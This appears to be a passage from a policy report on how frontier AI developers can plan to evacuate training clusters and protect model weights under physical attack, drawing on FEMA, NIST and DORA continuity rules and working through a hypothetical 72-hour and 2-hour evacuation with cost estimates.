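### What governments and banks already have to plan

The *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024) from FEMA, the US government's emergency management agency, requires federal agencies to plan for losing their buildings. It gives them four options: spreading work out beforehand, hardening the site, relocating, and "devolution", which means handing authority and work to staff who are already somewhere else. Devolution is the closest to failover. FEMA says it can bring downtime close to zero, and suggests using it to keep work going while other staff travel to their new site.

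An agency must be able to carry out its plans with little or no notice and keep essential work going for at least 30 days. Staff who would take over through devolution train every year, and every year they must test that the systems work at the site they would use. The directive distinguishes functions that can never stop from those that can wait much longer. It binds only federal bodies, but according to WaterISAC's *FEMA Releases Updated Continuity Guidance Circular Document* (2024), FEMA wrote a companion circular for private organisations as well. An AI company could therefore follow the same approach voluntarily.

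NIST's guide to contingency planning for federal computer systems, SP 800-34, calls for more exact targets. The owner of a system decides how long the work that depends on it can stop, how quickly the system has to be running again, and how much loss of recent data is acceptable. Recovery time matters most for a chatbot, while the limit on data loss matters more for a training run because it determines how often the developer has to send a checkpoint to another site.

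The guide also distinguishes "hot" sites, which have working equipment, from "cold" ones, which have only space and utilities. A developer that brings its own racks is moving to a cold site, which takes the longest to start up.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required similar planning from banks and other financial firms since January 2025. Firms must set recovery targets for each function and test their continuity plans at least once a year, including the switch to backup systems. The technical rules under the act list physical attacks among the scenarios to consider. Central counterparties, which guarantee trades between other firms, must be able to restore critical functions within two hours. They can do this because they keep a second set of machines, so the same target for a frontier training run would in effect require a second cluster.

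Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework tie safeguards to how dangerous a model's capabilities are, and signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to manage severe risks and protect weights. These commitments presumably still apply after a move, because the model is just as dangerous as before. But an operator also has to know whether the night manager may cut the power, and a promised level of protection doesn't settle that.

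The US government could do more to help operators plan. No federal agency is responsible for leading a national response to an attack on data centres, according to *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the American Security Project, a Washington think tank. The government has not made data centres their own critical infrastructure sector. Its 2025 AI Action Plan called for high-security standards for military and intelligence data centres, but nobody had produced those standards by June 2026.

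### The decisions, in order

**Warning signs.** An operator needs to decide beforehand which events start which steps. A strike on a similar site nearby, an official warning, or an enemy video naming the building should each prompt it to send out a fresh checkpoint, because this takes little effort and does little harm if nothing happens. Shutting down the cluster is expensive and needs stronger evidence. For Amazon's customers in Bahrain, the loss of the first zone would have been a good trigger.

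FEMA distinguishes active triggers, where a leader gives the order, from passive ones, where staff act on set criteria because no leader is available. Passive triggers are useful when the phones are down, but an enemy may be able to set them off. If losing contact with headquarters made the system erase its weights, a saboteur could destroy the model by cutting a cable. Passive triggers should start only steps that the developer can undo, unless the developer has confirmed that a good copy exists elsewhere.

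**Who may order a move.** Someone on site needs the authority to stop the machines and send people away without calling the chief executive, and that person needs named deputies. On the EP-3, the officer overseeing destruction lost track of it because he was doing it himself. Whoever is in charge at a data centre should keep the inventory, stay near a phone and let others carry the drives. Different people should have the power to release the key to the remote copy, so that a single frightened or dishonest manager cannot both empty the building and unlock the model.

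**What goes first.** People without a task leave first. Small, irreplaceable items go next: the latest checkpoint, the access logs and any research data with no copy elsewhere. Chips go later because they are heavy, and ordinary servers can usually stay. This order depends on a good inventory. The Americans discovered some of the secret material on the EP-3 only when they got the aircraft back, because the list that the crew left behind was incomplete. The crew had also taken a great deal that the mission did not need. A developer can make an evacuation easier by deleting old experiments beforehand.

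**Where the reserved capacity is.** The contract has to cover power and cooling as well as floor space, and the site should not depend on the same substation as the original or be an obvious next target. Kevin Miller, chief technology officer at the software company IFS North America, suggests in TechTarget's *Middle East AWS attack highlights data center vulnerabilities* that data centres might help one another in emergencies, as electricity companies do. This is promising for ordinary servers, but competing AI developers would probably be reluctant to store their weights in one another's buildings.

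A relocation plan has to settle who holds the keys to the weights. The holders need to be in different places, and the developer has to replace any who leave the company. Each year, the developer should test the holders by having them unlock a dummy file at the second site. The holders also need a way to verify requests, such as calling back on a number they already have, because someone trying to steal the weights may well call them during a real crisis.

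**How staff record custody.** Each crate and drive needs a serial number, a numbered seal and a signature whenever it changes hands. One person should keep a copy of the record away from the site. The EP-3's crew could not keep a list of what they threw out, so the reviewers had to rely partly on memory. If a drive goes missing, a good record at least lets the developer identify it and check whether it was encrypted.

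The developer has to set the order of the earlier checks on access lists, hardware, network isolation and monitoring, and decide who is responsible for making sure they pass before restart. Someone other than the engineer under pressure to restart should sign them off. The developer also has to decide in peacetime which checks it would waive, if any, and for which models, because a developer that is losing money will find it much easier to argue itself out of a rule.

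**The plan would have to settle who outside the company is told about the move, and when.** The state that licensed the chips should be told before the move begins and, where possible, should already have approved the destination. Evaluators need to know before the model restarts. Users can wait until their service moves, and the public doesn't need to know the address. If weights go missing on the way, reporting deadlines may apply. The EU code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report the incidents it covers. Miller wants legislation to protect companies from legal risk when they move data out of a damaged site.

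### A hypothetical evacuation with 72 hours' warning

In this invented example, a developer is training a trillion-parameter model on 20,000 chips when its government warns of an attack within 72 hours. An encrypted copy of the developer's last finished model is already abroad, and the most recent weekly courier has carried a checkpoint of the new one off site. A second site can serve users.

The cluster fills 278 racks, which would need about 40 megawatts at a new site. But the developer has only 25 packing crews, and each can prepare two racks a day. If they have two days, they can save 100 racks holding 7,200 chips. The developer has reserved a 15-megawatt hall 400 kilometres away, which is enough for those racks and their cooling. Paying for a bigger hall would make little sense because the crews couldn't fill it in time.

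| Hours after the warning | What the staff do |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | Call the government back to confirm the warning. Send home everyone without a task. Move users to the second site. |
| 1–3 | Save a checkpoint and write it to two sets of encrypted drives. Check both sets and send them by different routes. |
| 3–12 | Continue training. Send engineers to test the power and cooling at the reserved hall. Bring in lorries and crews. Tell the licensing state which serial numbers may move. |
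| 12 | Ask again whether the warning stands. If it does, save a last checkpoint and shut down the cluster. |
| 12–60 | Copy the last checkpoint and any unique training data to drives. Pack the racks with their switches, and send each lorry when it is full. |
| 60–66 | Stop packing, finished or not. Search the building for drives, laptops and papers, and compare the result with the inventory. |
| 66–68 | Confirm that the copies elsewhere are readable. Destroy the local keys, turn off the remaining machines and leave. |

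If the staff split the 16-terabyte checkpoint across 32 drives, each drive holds half a terabyte, which takes about 42 minutes to write and another 42 to read back.

The decision at hour 12 is the most important, because the developer loses very little computing time before then. Shutting down for the remaining 60 hours loses 1.2 million chip-hours. Moving the racks loses more. If the 7,200 chips that move are out of use for 30 days, they alone account for about 5.2 million lost chip-hours. The 12,800 chips left behind can restart if no attack comes, but engineers have to either rearrange the training run to fit them or pause it until the rest are running again.

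By the earlier break-even estimate, moving the racks is worthwhile if the chance of a strike that destroys a third of the chips is above about 8%. A specific warning from a competent government probably means the chance is higher than that. If the developer had no hall to move them to, it could still store the racks in a dry warehouse. They would be safe there, but unusable until the developer found power for them, which could take months. The developer would therefore need a much more convincing warning to justify the move.

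With only two hours, the order of the decisions stays the same but most of the answers change.

| | 72 hours | 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| People | Most leave in the first hour, the last at hour 68 | Most leave at once, the last after about 70 minutes |
| Finished model | Key holders unlock the copy abroad if the second site needs it | The same |
| Training run | Continues until hour 12, then leaves on checked drives | Stops at once and leaves on one unchecked set of drives |
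| Training data | Staff copy whatever exists nowhere else | Stays behind |
| Chips | 7,200 move and 12,800 stay, switched off | All 20,000 stay, switched off |
| Local keys | Staff destroy them once the other copies pass a test | Staff destroy them if capture is likely, and otherwise take them along |
| Licensing state | Hears before the first lorry leaves | Gets a message, written in advance, as staff leave |

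The staff might spend ten minutes confirming the warning and five saving the checkpoint. Copying it to drives would then take until minute 57, leaving about an hour to switch off the machines and get well away. Sending it over even a 10-gigabit connection would take longer. Checking the drives on site would take until about minute 99, and it would be wrong to ask anyone to stay in a likely target for that. Engineers can check them at the other end instead. If the drives are unreadable, the developer can use the last courier's copy and lose at most a week of training, or about 3.4 million chip-hours.

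The two-hour case also changes the decision about keys. If the threat is a drone, staff should take the local key, because the disks they leave behind may hold the only good copy of the past week's work. If an army is coming, they should destroy the key and accept the risk of losing that week's work. The plan should settle this beforehand, because two hours is too little time to debate it.

A developer that had prepared nothing could send only 9 gigabytes, less than 1% of the finished weights, in two hours over a line limited to 10 megabits a second. Its staff could still fill any spare drives they found, but while copying they would also have to choose a destination and work out who could open the files.

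### Why a short plan may be better

The strongest objection to all this is the cost of the reserved hall. Suppose building one costs $10 million a megawatt, a round figure for the shell, power and cooling. A 15-megawatt hall then costs $150 million, and at 8% a year that capital costs $12 million annually. If a chip costs $40,000, the 7,200 chips that could be saved by moving them there are worth $288 million. The hall pays for itself only if the annual chance of an attack that would destroy all of them is above about 4%, or about 12% if an attack would destroy a third.

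Even that overstates the value of an empty hall, which helps only if there is enough warning of an attack to pack. Amazon's customers had no such warning before drones first hit its Gulf sites. Most developers in safe countries should not keep an empty hall. A developer in the Gulf might reasonably keep one, though it could reduce the cost by filling the hall with older servers that it is willing to unplug.

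Spare capacity elsewhere is often better value. The same 7,200 chips cost far more than an empty hall, but they can do useful work every day and take over immediately in an emergency. This suits a company that mostly runs finished models. A fully duplicated data centre, with a second set of AI hardware, power and cooling, is much more expensive. The American Security Project estimates that the United States needs at least $500 billion of extra investment in AI computing by 2030, and $2 billion in cyber and physical defences, to close its current gaps. It also says that about 60% of the data centre capacity planned for 2027 had stalled as of May 2026, so a developer may not find spare capacity even if it can pay.

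The $2 billion figure covers the whole country and doesn't estimate what it would take to stop a determined drone attack on one site, so it doesn't show that defending a data centre would be cheap. Air defence also protects the substation, the neighbours and the staff, which no relocation plan can do. But companies generally cannot shoot drones down themselves, so they depend on a government that may have hospitals and power stations to protect first. A developer can reasonably press for better air defence, but it still needs a backup copy of its weights.

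Elaborate plans also create new security risks. A spy who obtained a complete plan would learn where the weights will go, who can unlock them and when the guards will be busiest. Each extra key holder, standby contractor and emergency account gives an attacker another person or password to compromise. FEMA requires agencies to protect their continuity plans for similar reasons. A developer can keep the destination and the key holders' names in separate documents and let most staff see only the page that covers their own role. Annual drills should use dummy files to avoid exposing the real model.

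The EP-3 had a detailed plan on board that nobody opened, which is evidence against long plans. Most developers would probably benefit most from a recent encrypted copy stored elsewhere, a local key that staff can destroy, a few people with clear authority and a yearly drill. These cost little compared with the cluster and would still work with two hours' notice. A reserved hall, packing crews and lorries on call make sense only for a developer that faces a real chance of attack and can expect several days' warning.
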